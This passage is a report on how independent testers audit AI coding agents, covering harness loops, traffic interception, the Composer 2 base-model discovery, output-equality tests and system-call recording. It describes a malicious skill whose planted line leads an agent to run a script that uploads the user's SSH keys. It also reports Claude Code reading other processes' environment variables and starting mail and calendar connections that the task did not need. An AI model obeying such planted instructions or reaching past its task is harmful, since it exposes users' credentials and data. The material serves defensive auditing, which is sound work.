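# Independent testing of AI coding agents and agent frameworks: methods and findings

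## What is an AI agent, and what do vendors say about theirs?

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a language model to do software work. It reads a project's files, edits them, runs commands and then reports what it did. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are two well-known examples. A user types a request in ordinary English, such as a description of a bug, and the agent may take dozens of steps on the user's computer before it answers. Some products divide the work among several agents, and the software that passes messages between them is called an orchestration framework.

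Most public information about these products comes from the companies that sell them. Independent testers check the products directly by reading network traffic and source code, recording what an agent does on a computer, giving it controlled tasks, and comparing its reports with the record. The field is young, and much of its evidence comes from 2026 preprints, which are papers posted before peer review.

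### One request, step by step

A language model takes in text and produces text. It cannot open a file or run a program by itself, so developers wrap it in a program called a harness (or "scaffold" in some papers), which supplies its instructions and tools. An agent is a model that a harness runs in a loop. The model's output names an action, the harness carries it out, and the result becomes part of the model's next input.

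Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, a manual page for developers who build on Claude Code, traces the request "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts". The harness first sends the model the system prompt (its standing instructions), a list of the available tools, any earlier conversation, and the request. The model replies with a tool call, a structured piece of text that names a tool and its inputs, in this case the command that runs the project's tests. The harness runs the command and returns the output, which shows three failures. The model's second reply calls for two files, the faulty code and its tests, and the harness returns their contents. The third reply contains calls to edit the code and rerun the tests, and this time all three pass. The fourth contains no tool call, only the agent's final report: "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now."

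The harness stops because the last reply contains no tool call. This rule does not involve comparing that reply with the test output. In Anthropic's example the two agree, and a user could confirm this from the run log, the harness's record of messages, actions and results. Claude Code saves such a log as a plain text file on the user's machine, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*.

Codex runs much the same loop. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), written by an OpenAI engineer, explains that the model receives a system message whose content OpenAI's server controls, the tool definitions and instructions that Codex supplies, a description of the sandbox (the restricted area in which commands run), any instructions from the user's own files, a note of the current folder, and finally the user's request. Codex sends the whole conversation again with every call because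 the server does not keep it between calls. When the conversation grows too long for the model's context window, the most text it can handle in one call, Codex replaces it with a shorter version. Claude Code does something similar, and Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may get lost. An agent can therefore stop following an instruction partway through a job even though nobody changed the instruction or the model.

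### One product name, many behaviours

Claude Code is a product whose behavior depends on the combination of model, harness, settings and version.

In the most careful comparison so far, the choice of model made the largest difference to how many tasks an agent solved. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) tested seven models in three harnesses: Claude Code, OpenCode and the minimal mini-SWE-agent. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports with tests that check whether a fix works. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 to 38 of the 45 hardest tasks, depending on the harness, while the small open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 10 to 15.

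Swapping the harness had much less effect. Liu and Han also repeated runs with nothing changed, which most earlier comparisons had not done. At the median, a new harness changed the outcome of about 13% of the hard tasks, and so did a rerun with the same harness. Some differences were larger. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 percentage points with one model, apparently because it did not continue replies that hit a length limit, but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with another. Cost was even less predictable. The most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest with some models, but three to four times as much with another. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) had already reported a similar pattern with three harnesses, two models and 50 command-line tasks. Success rates differed by 0 to 8 points, while the number of tokens (word fragments,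 the unit in which vendors bill) used per solved task differed 40-fold.

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026), a single-author preprint, kept the model fixed and changed only how one harness handles a long conversation. Complete solutions rose from 43 to 72 out of 169 tasks. The model had a window of only 20,480 tokens, so the harness constantly had to discard text, and what it discarded affected the results. The most likely reading of the three papers together is that the harness has a large effect on success when context space is short or when it handles a particular model badly, and otherwise mainly affects cost.

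Success rates also don't capture every difference in how harnesses behave. Two harnesses can solve the same number of tasks even if only one asks for confirmation before deleting a file, or if they send different data over the network.

Users can limit how many tool-using turns an agent takes. In the four-step example above, a limit of two would have stopped the agent before it edited anything. Users can also set how much reasoning the model does and choose a permission mode, which determines when the harness must ask for approval. In one mode, Claude Code asks before every file edit and shell command. In another, it edits files without asking, and in a third, it only proposes a plan.

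Agents also change version more often than most users would guess. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model*, counted between 1.5 and 18 releases a week for five open-source harnesses, against fewer than one a week for two established developer tools. They then connected 35 successive releases of one harness, Qwen Code, to the same model on their own server and ran each release twice on 50 tasks. The number of solved tasks showed no statistically significant improvement, but later releases used nearly twice as many tokens and tool calls. The increase in token and tool use is the firmer result, because 50 tasks could be too few to detect a modest gain in tasks solved. Liu and Han calculate that a comparison on 45 tasks detects a gap of a dozen points only about half the time.

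A new version can also change which actions an agent takes without asking the user. Anthropic states that, from version 2.1.283, interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and VS Code start by default in Auto mode, in which a classifier reviews most actions and blocks the risky ones instead of asking the user. In earlier versions, Auto was the default only on certain subscription plans. How often Claude Code asks for approval may therefore differ considerably between users.

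### What vendors publish

Vendors describe their agents in several kinds of document, and each supports a different sort of claim.

A manual describes how the product should work and how to configure it. The better ones are precise about limits. Bolin points out that the Codex sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, and that tools from outside add-ons must enforce their own restrictions. Someone who had only heard that Codex "has a sandbox" would probably get this wrong. A changelog lists what the vendor changed in each release, so customers can check whether an old description still holds, but few will read it when there are 18 releases a week.

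A system card is a report in which a developer describes its tests for dangerous abilities and misbehaviour, usually in a model rather than a product. Vendors present their evidence of safety mainly in these reports. As evidence of ability, they cite benchmark results, which give the share of a standard set of tasks that an agent solved. Benchmark claims need the most care because small gains can be noise. Liu and Han cite one vendor that advertises a lead of 2.4 points over Claude Code, and an earlier study in which scores varied by 2.2 to 6 points across ten identical reruns.

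### The AI Agent Index

*The AI Agent Index*, compiled by a group of academics, is the most systematic survey of this material. The first edition (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) covered 67 systems, with 33 fields of information for each. Thirteen systems (19.4%) had a public safety policy, five had published internal safety evaluations and six had external ones.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the second edition, appeared in February 2026 and covers fewer systems than the first in more depth. It includes 30 of 95 candidates: twelve chat applications with tools, five browser agents and thirteen business platforms. Each had to act with some autonomy, come from a significant developer or attract wide interest, and work off the shelf for general purposes. Claude Code and Codex met that last condition. It excluded narrower coding products such as GitHub Copilot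 and frameworks that need a programmer to set them up, so the index omits a good part of the market for coding agents.

Seven of the authors filled in 45 fields for each of the 30 systems, in six categories: the product, the company and its accountability, technical capabilities, autonomy and control, interaction with the wider web, and safety and evaluation. Each person handled the same fields for every system, which helps consistency, and a second person reviewed every entry. They used only public sources, as of 31 December 2025. Companies had four weeks to send corrections. About a quarter replied in some form, and the developers of only four systems added anything substantive.

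The gaps in public information are concentrated in safety. Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of 240 safety fields (eight for each system). They found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 systems and no information on third-party testing for 23. In *Further Details*, the AI Agent Index's web page on its methods, the team adds that 13 systems operate at the highest levels of autonomy, and that developers disclose safety evaluations of the agent itself for only four of those: ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Developers report scores on capability tests for nine of the 30 systems.

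These counts do not quite add up. The paper names three systems with documented third-party testing, which together with the 23 leaves four systems unexplained. The two editions also do not establish a trend, because the second used different criteria and dropped most of the academic projects that had enlarged the first.

### The best-documented agent

In the AI Agent Index, Claude Code was the only system for which Staufer and colleagues found information for all eight safety fields. They printed its entry as their sample, and it is a useful example of what good documentation covers. The entry lists what the agent can read and change (files, shell commands, outside tools), which actions need approval, how a user can stop it, and how much of its reasoning the user can see. It also covers the sandbox, the company's security certifications, its scheme for reporting vulnerabilities, and a known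 cyber-espionage campaign that used the product.

Although every box under these headings is filled, the entry cites only the system card of Claude Opus 4.5 for the risks evaluated, the internal safety results and the third-party tests. Claude Opus 4.5 is a model, and users of Claude Code can pick others. The card also provides no evidence about the harness in later versions. The paper is inconsistent about which agents have their own system cards. One passage counts Claude Code among four that do, while another lists only two, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

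Staufer and colleagues opened accounts and tried demos where they could, but they did no experimental testing of how the agents behave, as they acknowledge. Their entry on Claude Code repeats Anthropic's statement that it can write only to the folder where it started and the folders below. Somebody could check this by setting a task that invites writing elsewhere and watching the disk, but the entry records only Anthropic's claim. Tests could also check whether approval requests appear when they should, what data leaves the machine, and whether the final report matches the work, but Staufer and colleagues did not test these either.

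In the Index, "None found" means that the annotators found no public information, while "None" means that they confirmed there was none. A company with 20 unpublished safety tests and a company with no tests can therefore both be marked "None found".

### Omissions, false statements and old ones

When a test reveals behaviour that the documentation doesn't lead one to expect, the tester has to decide whether the vendor omitted it or made a false statement. It is an omission if the vendor never mentioned the behaviour. To show this, the tester must demonstrate the behaviour and search the documents thoroughly, and the vendor can always reply that the answer was on another page. If the vendor wrote that the product does one thing and it does another, the statement is false. This is a more serious charge and needs more exact evidence, namely the sentence, the version it describes, and a run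 of that version under the stated settings.

Vendors' descriptions of their agents can go out of date. The AI Agent Index entry describes Claude Code as "read-only by default", with explicit approval for edits and commands, based on Anthropic's documentation at the end of 2025. Anthropic has since changed the default and updated its manual, so a tester who checked a current version in Auto mode against that entry would appear to have found a false claim by the company.

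Some cases remain unclear even with outside evidence. Anthropic states that its web crawlers obey robots.txt, the file that tells automated visitors which parts of a website to leave alone. The same entry also cites site operators who reported very heavy crawling, and crawlers that seemed to ignore their wishes until new rules took effect. Anthropic's statement may be false, or it may have left out a delay.

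### Who counts as independent

The term "third-party testing" covers very different arrangements, depending on who chose the test, who ran it, who paid for it, and who could publish the result. A test is fully independent when the vendor had none of these roles, and many tests are independent in only some of these respects.

An outside firm, PacketLabs, carried out penetration testing (an attempt to break in) on the Breeze agents of HubSpot, a business-software company, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results. The third-party item in Claude Code's entry is a benchmark from Gray Swan, an AI security company, but the results appear in Anthropic's own system card, where Anthropic decides what to print. The Index itself is more independent of the vendors. Staufer and colleagues chose the fields and filled them in, a research programme called MATS paid stipends to two of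 them, and companies could propose corrections but had no veto.

A test that is independent in this sense isn't necessarily good, and a vendor's careful experiment can be more useful than an outsider's sloppy one. Independent testing is also limited by what testers can access. Ben Sghaier and colleagues could hold the model constant because they ran it on their own server and had access to every release of Qwen Code. They left out Claude Code because its source code is closed.

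## Which model answers, and what is it told?

Claude Code's source is closed, but the program runs on the customer's machine and the model runs on a server elsewhere, so everything the program sends to the model crosses the network. The customer controls one end of that connection, and a tester can copy the messages there. This is the easiest way to find out which model a product requests and what instructions go with the request. Source code, where a tester can get it, shows what the program could send in other circumstances.

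### Reading an agent's traffic

Encryption hides the contents of these messages, so someone who only records the network traffic learns little more than the names of the servers. To read the contents, testers use a proxy, a program that receives each message from one side and passes it to the other. The blog post *Inspecting Claude Code's Network Traffic with Linux Namespaces and MITM Proxying* explains how to do this with the free program mitmproxy.

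When an encrypted connection begins, the server proves its identity with a certificate, a small file that the client accepts only if an authority it trusts has signed it. When the tester starts the proxy program mitmproxy on their own computer, it creates its own signing authority. The tester then launches Claude Code with three extra settings. Two send its web traffic through the proxy, and the third adds the proxy's authority to those Claude Code trusts. When Claude Code connects to Anthropic's server, the proxy presents a certificate it has just made in that server's name, and Claude Code accepts it. The proxy decrypts the request, saves it to a file, and forwards it to the real server over a second encrypted connection. The reply comes back the same way and is saved in the same file. The settings apply to one process, so other programs on the computer keep their usual protection.

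The saved transcript, from version 2.1.168, contained the calls to the model and usage metrics sent to Datadog, a monitoring company. When the tester had Claude Code fetch a web page, the request went from the user's machine to the website without passing through Anthropic, under the name "Claude-User". The transcript also contained the user's access token in readable form, so anyone publishing such a transcript as evidence should remove the token first.

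Proxies can miss some requests. In *Peeking Into Claude Code* (2026), another programmer describes trying one on version 2.1.50 in February 2026. It captured telemetry, configuration and update requests but no conversation with the model. By then Anthropic distributed Claude Code as a single file built with Bun, a system that runs JavaScript programs, and this file did not follow the proxy settings as expected. The programmer instead loaded a short script at start-up that replaced Claude Code's function for sending web requests with one that also saves a copy. The two posts conflict on whether proxy settings are enough, and it is hard to tell why because their versions and set-ups differ. Before concluding from a transcript that a product never sends something, a tester should check that the transcript contains the model calls.

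An earlier tool, claude-trace, used the same method. Mario Zechner wrote it for the versions of Claude Code that ran on Node, an older counterpart of Bun (Willison, 2025). It saves each request and its reply as raw data and as a browsable web page. When Willison asked Claude Code to find out where one of his projects stored its API keys, the trace showed a call to dispatch_agent, a tool that starts a second agent that can search and read files but cannot change them. According to the tool's description, this agent's outputs "should generally be trusted", and the user does not see them unless the main agent passes them on. Anthropic had chosen not to publish Claude Code's prompts, Willison notes, so a customer was unlikely to learn about this instruction without a trace.

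### What a Claude Code request contains

A captured Claude Code request contains the system prompt, the tool definitions, the conversation so far and the project's rules file (CLAUDE.md), if there is one. According to *Peeking Into Claude Code*, the harness assembles the system prompt from sections, and its wording depends on the mode, the available tools and details such as the operating system and current folder. The harness also inserts "system reminders" into the user's messages and the tool results.

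The programmer extracted 30 tool definitions from the program's code, then captured a request in print mode, in which Claude Code takes a single prompt, answers it and exits. That request offered the model only 18 tools. It left out 13 of the 30, including those for managing teams of agents, and included a web search tool that the extraction had missed. It also carried a reminder that the session was non-interactive. Experimenters often run agents non-interactively because a script can drive them, so they may be testing different tools and instructions from those that interactive users get.

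Anthropic now documents much of this traffic itself, for companies that route employees' requests to the model through their own server, called a gateway. It lists the addresses that Claude Code contacts and the headers it sends (labelled fields that travel with a message), and tells operators to expect new ones with new releases. It also describes an attribution block at the start of the system prompt, which contains the program's version and a fingerprint derived from the conversation. Anthropic's server removes this block before the model processes the prompt, provided the block arrives unchanged and still comes first. If the request goes to another company's server, the block reaches the model as part of the prompt. Users can turn the block off, but Anthropic says this setting exists for compatibility, not privacy, since on a direct connection Anthropic receives the whole request anyway.

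Because of this removal, even a perfect transcript differs slightly from the model's input. Anthropic discloses this edit, but a tester on the customer's side could detect an undisclosed one only through its effect on the replies.

Inspecting the traffic can also change it. A tester can capture requests by giving Claude Code the address of a gateway in place of Anthropic's. Claude Code then omits some data by default. For example, recent versions leave out headers they would send on a direct connection, which list the tools that have just run and how long each took. The gateway's log also won't include a few calls that go straight to Anthropic's server regardless of the address set, such as the page-fetching tool's safety check on web domains. A proxy like mitmproxy doesn't change the address and should come closer to ordinary use, but Claude Code still skips at least one start-up request,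 a connection test, when the user has configured a proxy.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

The best-known discovery from this kind of inspection concerns Cursor, Anysphere's code editor with a built-in agent. On 19 March 2026, Cursor launched Composer 2, a coding model for the editor. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2* describes the model as "frontier-level at coding" and lists it at $0.50 per million input tokens and $2.50 per million output tokens. The model scored 61.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, up from 47.9 for its predecessor, Composer 1.5, and 73.7 on SWE-bench Multilingual, up from 65.9.

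Cursor can edit its own page, so a dated news report is a better record of what the announcement left out. eWEEK's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (2026), published four days after the launch, reports that Cursor credited the gains to its first run of continued pretraining but did not name the model it started from. Continued pretraining means further training of an existing model on a large body of data, so an attentive reader could already have asked which model Cursor used.

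VentureBeat reports that a developer who goes by Fynn found out within hours by routing the editor's traffic through a local proxy and reading the model's name in an outgoing request: `accounts/anysphere/models/kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast`. Kimi K2.5 comes from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that publishes it under a licence permitting commercial use. The letters "rl" almost certainly stand for reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. "0317" looks like a date two days before the launch, and "fast" fits a quicker variant that Cursor sold at a higher price. Fynn concluded that Composer 2 was "just Kimi K2.5 with RL". Cursor had blocked this kind of interception for its previous model, Composer 1.5, and soon blocked it for Composer 2 too.

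Cursor confirmed the connection within hours. Lee Robinson, its vice president of developer education, said that about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model went into the Kimi base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, called it "a miss to not mention the Kimi base in our blog". Moonshot said that Cursor had used the model through an authorised partnership with Fireworks AI, a company that hosts models. VentureBeat suggests that Cursor's silence may have breached the attribution terms of Kimi's licence, but does not establish this. The reports establish that Cursor's launch post omitted the Kimi base, but they quote no false statement from the post.

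The one-quarter figure comes from Cursor, and neither news report mentions an outside check. It also doesn't measure how much of Composer 2's ability comes from Kimi, because the same amount of computing power can produce very different improvements at different stages of training. Running both models in one harness on the same tasks would be better evidence of that.

Cursor has since been open about the base model. In *A technical report on Composer 2*, Rush says that Cursor started from Kimi K2.5, continued its pretraining on data with an emphasis on code, and then applied large-scale reinforcement learning. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives the model 1.04 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), of which 32 billion are active at a time. VentureBeat's figures for Kimi K2.5 are the same after rounding. Fynn was therefore right about the base, but the "just" was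 unfair because it left out the continued pretraining, which the identifier didn't show. The successor, Composer 2.5, also started from Kimi, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

### What a model name proves

The model name in a request is only a label, and the server can answer with any model. Fynn's capture proved that the editor requested a model listed under Kimi's name in Anysphere's own account. This was strong evidence that the model was based on Kimi, because few companies would name their own model after a competitor's without a reason. But only Cursor's confirmation settled the matter. Fynn remarked that Cursor could at least have renamed the model. Had Cursor called it "composer-2", the same capture would have revealed nothing about the base model.

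Labels also help show which model an experiment actually tested. In the single-author preprint *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) ran four agents to measure the effect of a rules file, then looked up the model names in the agents' own records.

| Agent | Model set on the command line | Model name in the records |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code 2.1.307 | none | claude-opus-5-5 in all 276 steps |
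| Codex CLI 0.163.0 | none | gpt-6.1-sol in all 169 session files |
| Gemini CLI 0.65.0 | gemini-3.8-flash | gemini-3.8-flash alone in 49 steps, together with gemini-3-flash-preview in 62 |
| OpenCode 1.19.3 | deepseek/deepseek-chat | none |

Dhuri had committed to a particular model for Codex before the experiment, but the command did not specify it, so Codex used its default. The mistake was discovered only because Codex records the model's name in a session file on the user's machine. Without that record, nobody would know which model Dhuri was testing when he found that the rules file lowered Codex's score.

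Most steps in the Gemini CLI records contain two model names, although the command specified one. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven agents, describes a router in Gemini CLI that can send each request to a different Gemini model. The router is a likely explanation, but the study examined an older version than Dhuri's, and Dhuri doesn't give a cause, so this remains a guess. In OpenCode's case, the model name "deepseek-chat" is an alias whose target the provider can change, and neither OpenCode's output nor Dhuri's log recorded which model it pointed to that day.

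A harness can also send requests that look like another product's. Barbaste and colleagues found in the code of Pi, a small open-source agent, that when a user logs in with a Claude subscription, Pi sends the opening line of Claude Code's system prompt, its headers and its spelling of the tool names. A server that classified requests by these features would count Pi's traffic as Claude Code's.

### Comparing outputs instead of names

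Instead of relying on labels, a tester can compare a service's replies with those of a known model. A language model picks its words partly at random, so two different replies to the same prompt don't show that the models differ. The tester therefore collects many replies from each, using the same prompts, and tests the hypothesis that P = Q, where P is the probability distribution of the known model's replies and Q is that of the service's.

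The tester measures how far apart the two sets of replies are, then works out how often a gap that large would arise by chance. One standard way is to mix all the replies, split them at random into two new sets, measure the gap again, and repeat many times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits produce a gap as large as the original, the tester rejects the hypothesis that the two sources are the same.

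*Model Equality Testing* (2024) introduced this framing for language-model services, compared several candidate tests, and released a dataset of one million replies from five models. The dataset includes replies from commercial services, from quantised copies (which store the model's numbers less precisely to save money) and from watermarked ones (which leave a detectable pattern in the choice of words). The method can therefore address subtler changes than a complete swap, such as when a provider serves a cheaper copy of the right model and still reports the correct name.

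*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) later applied the test to shadow APIs, unofficial services that sell access to well-known models. The paper used the test as a second check alongside LLMmap, a fingerprinting tool that identifies the model behind a service from its answers. The test covered three services and eight model configurations, using four sets of prompts that ranged from competition mathematics to harmful requests. At one service, replies sold as coming from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 differed significantly from the official models' replies on both mathematics and science questions, and LLMmap's results agreed.

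Agreement between two methods matters here because a single test can fail by chance. If every configuration was tested on every set of prompts, there were 32 tests, and at a 5% threshold one or two would fail even if all the services were honest. Passing is also weak evidence, and *Real Money, Fake Models* warns that it does not certify faithful service, because the test covers only the samples collected. A service could use the genuine model for some customers or at some hours and a cheaper one the rest of the time.

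The test would probably not have revealed that Composer 2 was built on Kimi K2.5. It can show that two models differ, but after so much further training, Composer 2 differs from Kimi K2.5 just as a model trained from scratch would. The test is better suited to checking whether a service runs the model it advertises. With a closed model, the only reference is the vendor's own service, so a customer can detect a substitution by a reseller but not by the vendor. For a coding agent, both sides also need identical system prompts and tool definitions, since any difference in these changes the replies. A proxy transcript contains the exact text to send.

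### Reading the source code

A tester can read a program's code to learn what it does in situations that the recorded traffic doesn't cover, such as an agent getting stuck in a loop. Barbaste and colleagues did this for eleven systems, including Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and OpenCode, with about four million lines of code in total. They examined one exact version of each, mostly from July 2026, and described seven parts: the agent loop, the connection to the model, the tools, memory, safety controls, the coordination of several agents, and extensions. They did not rank the systems or measure their performance. OpenClaw is a messaging assistant that hands coding tasks to other agents, so the paper also gives some of its counts for the other ten alone.

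The study includes Claude Code because its source code was exposed by accident. In March 2026 its public package on npm, the main registry for JavaScript software, contained a source map, a file that links a product's compressed code to the developers' original code. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *SDAD*, cite press reports that the code ran to roughly 512,000 lines in almost two thousand files. Barbaste and colleagues worked from one of the copies that spread. Their description of Claude Code therefore dates from March, while those of most of the other agents date from July, and they warn that the product on sale in July may differ.

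The agents share the same basic loop but differ in how they handle repeated tool calls, confine commands and check finished work. Gemini CLI aborts after five identical tool calls in a row. OpenCode asks the user what to do after three, and Claude Code, Codex and Pi have no automatic check for repetition. Codex and Gemini CLI can confine commands with the operating system's built-in protections on three operating systems. Claude Code's sandbox was optional, and OpenCode and Pi have none. Hermes, an agent from the company Nous Research, adds a check at the end of a run. If the agent has changed code without producing fresh evidence that the code works, the harness rejects its final answer and makes the agent continue working.

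Their system prompts differ just as much. Pi's is 30 to 40 lines long. OpenCode has nine different prompts and picks one by the model's name. Hermes sends extra instructions about tool use to GPT, Gemini and several other models but never to Claude, and comments in its code cite failures its developers observed in particular models. In harnesses like these, changing the model also changes the instructions. Liu and Han ran seven models in OpenCode, so some of the differences they measured may come from the prompts rather than the models.

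A prompt that appears in an agent's source code may not be in use. Codex's source, for example, still contains old prompt templates that nothing in the program refers to. Claude Code's source contains numerical limits on the length of replies and a rule against claiming that all tests pass when the output shows failures. Both are in sections that Anthropic first included in versions for its own staff, so a tester who relied on the source alone could wrongly attribute the rule about tests to the public product.

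According to the description of the editing tool that OpenCode sends to the model, an edit will fail with an error if the agent has not read the file first. But Barbaste and colleagues found nothing in the tool's code that tracks which files the agent has read. Someone with only a transcript of the traffic might have reported a safeguard that doesn't exist.

A third way to check how a product behaves is to try its settings on an installed copy. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, compared his statements about the product with Anthropic's documentation, first in August 2026 and again in November for version 2.1.322. He used a running installation to check the words that set how much reasoning the model does, the permission modes the program accepts on the command line, and the options its help command prints. Small differences between the documented and accepted values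 can matter in an experiment, because if the program ignores a setting, it uses the default, much as it did when the model name was missing in Dhuri's Codex runs. Soldani marks claims as "UNVERIFIED" if only an installed copy could settle them and he did not test them. Most of the book relies on the documentation, though, and will repeat any errors in it.

The handbook also shows how someone can wrongly conclude that a vendor left something out. An automated summary of the documentation reported that three of Claude Code's capabilities did not exist, but the original pages showed that they did. Soldani then relied only on the original text. He also lists 21 widely repeated claims about Claude Code that he found to be wrong, incomplete or the reverse of the truth.

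These methods reveal little of what happens on the vendor's server. According to Barbaste and colleagues, Codex downloads its current prompts from OpenAI while it runs and uses the copy in its own files only as a fallback. OpenAI can therefore change the agent's instructions without releasing a new version of the program. The prompt for GPT-5.2 told the agent not to commit its changes (save them to the project's history) on its own initiative, but the prompt for GPT-5.6 has no such rule. A tester who reads only the source code could miss a change like this, while one who captures the traffic would find it in the next request. Bolin's account of the Codex loop also mentions a system message whose content OpenAI's server controls, and neither tester would see it.

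## What does the agent do on the computer that its own log omits?

When an agent runs a script, its log shows the command and whatever the script printed, but not which files the script opened or which servers it contacted. To learn that, a tester has to record the computer's activity from outside the agent.

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, preprint, October 2026) illustrates what an agent's log can omit with a malicious "skill", a folder of instructions and scripts that developers give an agent for a certain kind of task. The skill is for checking citations, but an attacker has added a line that tells the agent to run `sync_cache.sh` to refresh a cache. The script uploads the user's private SSH keys, which give access to other computers, and then does the check that the user expected. The run log contains one command that finished without an error, but the system calls (programs'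 requests to the operating system) show the upload program `curl` opening a key file and connecting to `drop.example.net`.

A harness can keep a fuller log than most do. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes TRACE, an auditing framework that adds a hidden logger to the small agent Pi. The logger saves the complete text assembled for each model call, every tool call, and any change to files in the workspace. This log is very good evidence of what the model was told, but the paper's list of logged data does not include files that a script only reads or the hosts it contacts. To cover this kind of activity, *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for security tests, attaches process, file and network events to each tool call in the log.

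### Recording from outside

On Linux, a program normally opens files, starts other programs and connects to networks through requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Testers can record these requests with the command-line tool strace, with Linux's audit system, or with eBPF, which runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel. If the recording covers every program the agent starts, directly or indirectly, it also includes the requests made by any script the agent runs.

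grith, a company that sells a security program for coding agents, tried this in March 2026. In grith's *Claude Code Attempted 752 /proc/\*/environ Reads*, Claude Code 2.1.72 and Codex CLI 0.113.0 each had to add about 20 lines of input checks to one file of a small web service. Both succeeded. Claude Code opened 2,779 different files and Codex 303, though most of Claude Code's were its own settings and plugins.

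Claude Code also tried to read the environment variables of 752 running processes and succeeded with 256, including the browser, Slack and the program that manages stored passwords. Environment variables are settings that a program receives when it starts, and they sometimes include access keys. Codex read no environment variables. Claude Code started the Gmail and Google Calendar connections that the tester had configured, and updated its plugins. The harness did all this routinely, though the task did not require it, and neither agent showed it to the user as a tool call.

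grith calls the scan legitimate and explains it as Claude Code's way of picking up variables set in the user's terminal. This is unconvincing, because a program started from a terminal receives the exported variables automatically. The recording proves that the scan happened on that machine, in both of Claude Code's runs, but leaves the reason open.

A recorder can also attribute activity to the wrong program. For *Codex Asks What Linux It Is Running On 96 Times*, grith asked newer versions of Codex and Claude Code to reply "ok", five times each. Codex started a median of 111 programs, 96 of them the same command for printing the name of the Linux distribution, while Claude Code started four. grith's first analysis selected events by clock time, so it counted network lookups from another session on the same machine as the agent's. After correcting this, grith still could not tell whether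 lookups of a Datadog address came from Claude Code or from other software. Claude Code is the likelier source, since the proxy transcript of an earlier version contained metrics sent to Datadog.

### How AgentSpy records a run

AgentSpy reduces this problem by giving each run its own machine. The tester writes configuration files that specify the system image, network, permissions, agent, model and time limits. AgentSpy then starts a small virtual computer from that image and installs what the task needs. Recording begins after this preparation and ends before AgentSpy copies the results out, so neither step counts as the agent's behaviour. Linux's audit system logs the system calls of the agent and every program it starts, and the network monitor Zeek supplies the names of the hosts they contact. AgentSpy leaves out frequent calls that name no file, host or program, such as requests for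 memory, to keep the logs manageable.

AgentSpy turns each log into a star-shaped graph. The centre stands for the whole run, and the points around it are the commands, files and hosts the agent used, each with a count. The graph leaves out the order of events and the process responsible for each. This lets a tester compare runs directly, because process numbers change from run to run while the names of files and hosts stay the same.

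To measure how similar two runs are, AgentSpy converts the counts for each type of resource into proportions. If p(r) is the proportion for resource r, the similarity of runs a and b is

sim(a, b) = Σ min(pₐ(r), p_b(r)) / Σ max(pₐ(r), p_b(r)).

In one run of the citation task described below, the agent connected to three publication databases: 145 times to Crossref, 15 times to OpenAlex and 15 times to Semantic Scholar. In another run, the counts were 125, 30 and 20. Both runs made 175 connections, so the counts can be used in place of proportions. Adding the smaller count for each database gives 155, and adding the larger gives 195. Dividing 155 by 195 gives a similarity of 0.79, on a scale from 0 for runs with nothing in common to 1 for runs with identical proportions. AgentSpy averages the results for commands, files and hosts.

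The tester can then apply two kinds of rules. An obligation is something the agent should do during a run, such as use the developers' guidance. AgentSpy can assess an obligation only after the run ends, and it reports a score, in this case the share of the skill's files that the agent used. A prohibition is something the agent must never do, such as read a private key, and a single system call is enough to raise an alert.

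### Nine passed tests and no successful lookup

The citation task comes from SkillsBench, a public set of tasks with accompanying skills. The agent receives a bibliography of 27 entries and must list the fabricated ones. According to the skill, the agent should search Google Scholar and PubMed for each entry, look up every DOI (a publication's permanent identifier) in Crossref, and run a validation script.

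Bühler and colleagues follow one run of Codex with the model GLM-5.3-flash. The agent noticed three entries with generic titles and suspicious DOI prefixes, such as 10.1234. It searched Crossref by title instead of by DOI and found matches for the genuine entries it tried, but only loose ones for the three suspects. It then tried Bing and DuckDuckGo, but its code extracted no titles from the results pages. The skill's Google Scholar script failed because a software library was missing. The agent reported the three entries as fabricated, based on their odd prefixes and the lack of a good match. It passed all nine tests, although none of the lookups that the skill prescribes had succeeded.

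The system calls show details that the run log omits. One piece of code, which the log treats as a single action, connected to Crossref 35 times to look up seven titles. The Google Scholar script contacted no host. The system calls also show that the agent reached Bing, but only the run log shows that the search produced nothing useful. Bühler and colleagues used both records to work out why the answer was poorly supported.

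The agent also passed the tests in two other runs, without the web searches or the Google Scholar script. The three runs had a similarity of 0.64 and differed most in their commands, which would lead a developer to the run that was unlike the other two. The agent used no more than two of the skill's 14 files in any run.

### Unrequested activity in successful runs

The full experiment covered 77 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks because the other ten would not run in AgentSpy's virtual machine. Codex attempted each task three times with each of three models.

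Bühler and colleagues first checked whether the graphs capture behaviour. They compared sets of three runs of one task with sets in which one or two runs came from a different task. Runs in the unmixed sets were more similar to each other in 92.2% of comparisons. The test was fairly easy because the other task was always the one with the least similar skill. The result shows that AgentSpy can distinguish very different tasks, but it could still miss a small departure within one task.

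They then kept only the 88 combinations of task and model in which all three runs passed the benchmark's tests. Two of the researchers read AgentSpy's report on each combination and flagged the combination if any of its three runs showed the behaviour in question.

| | GPT-5.6 Terra | DeepSeek V4 Flash | GLM-5.3-flash | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
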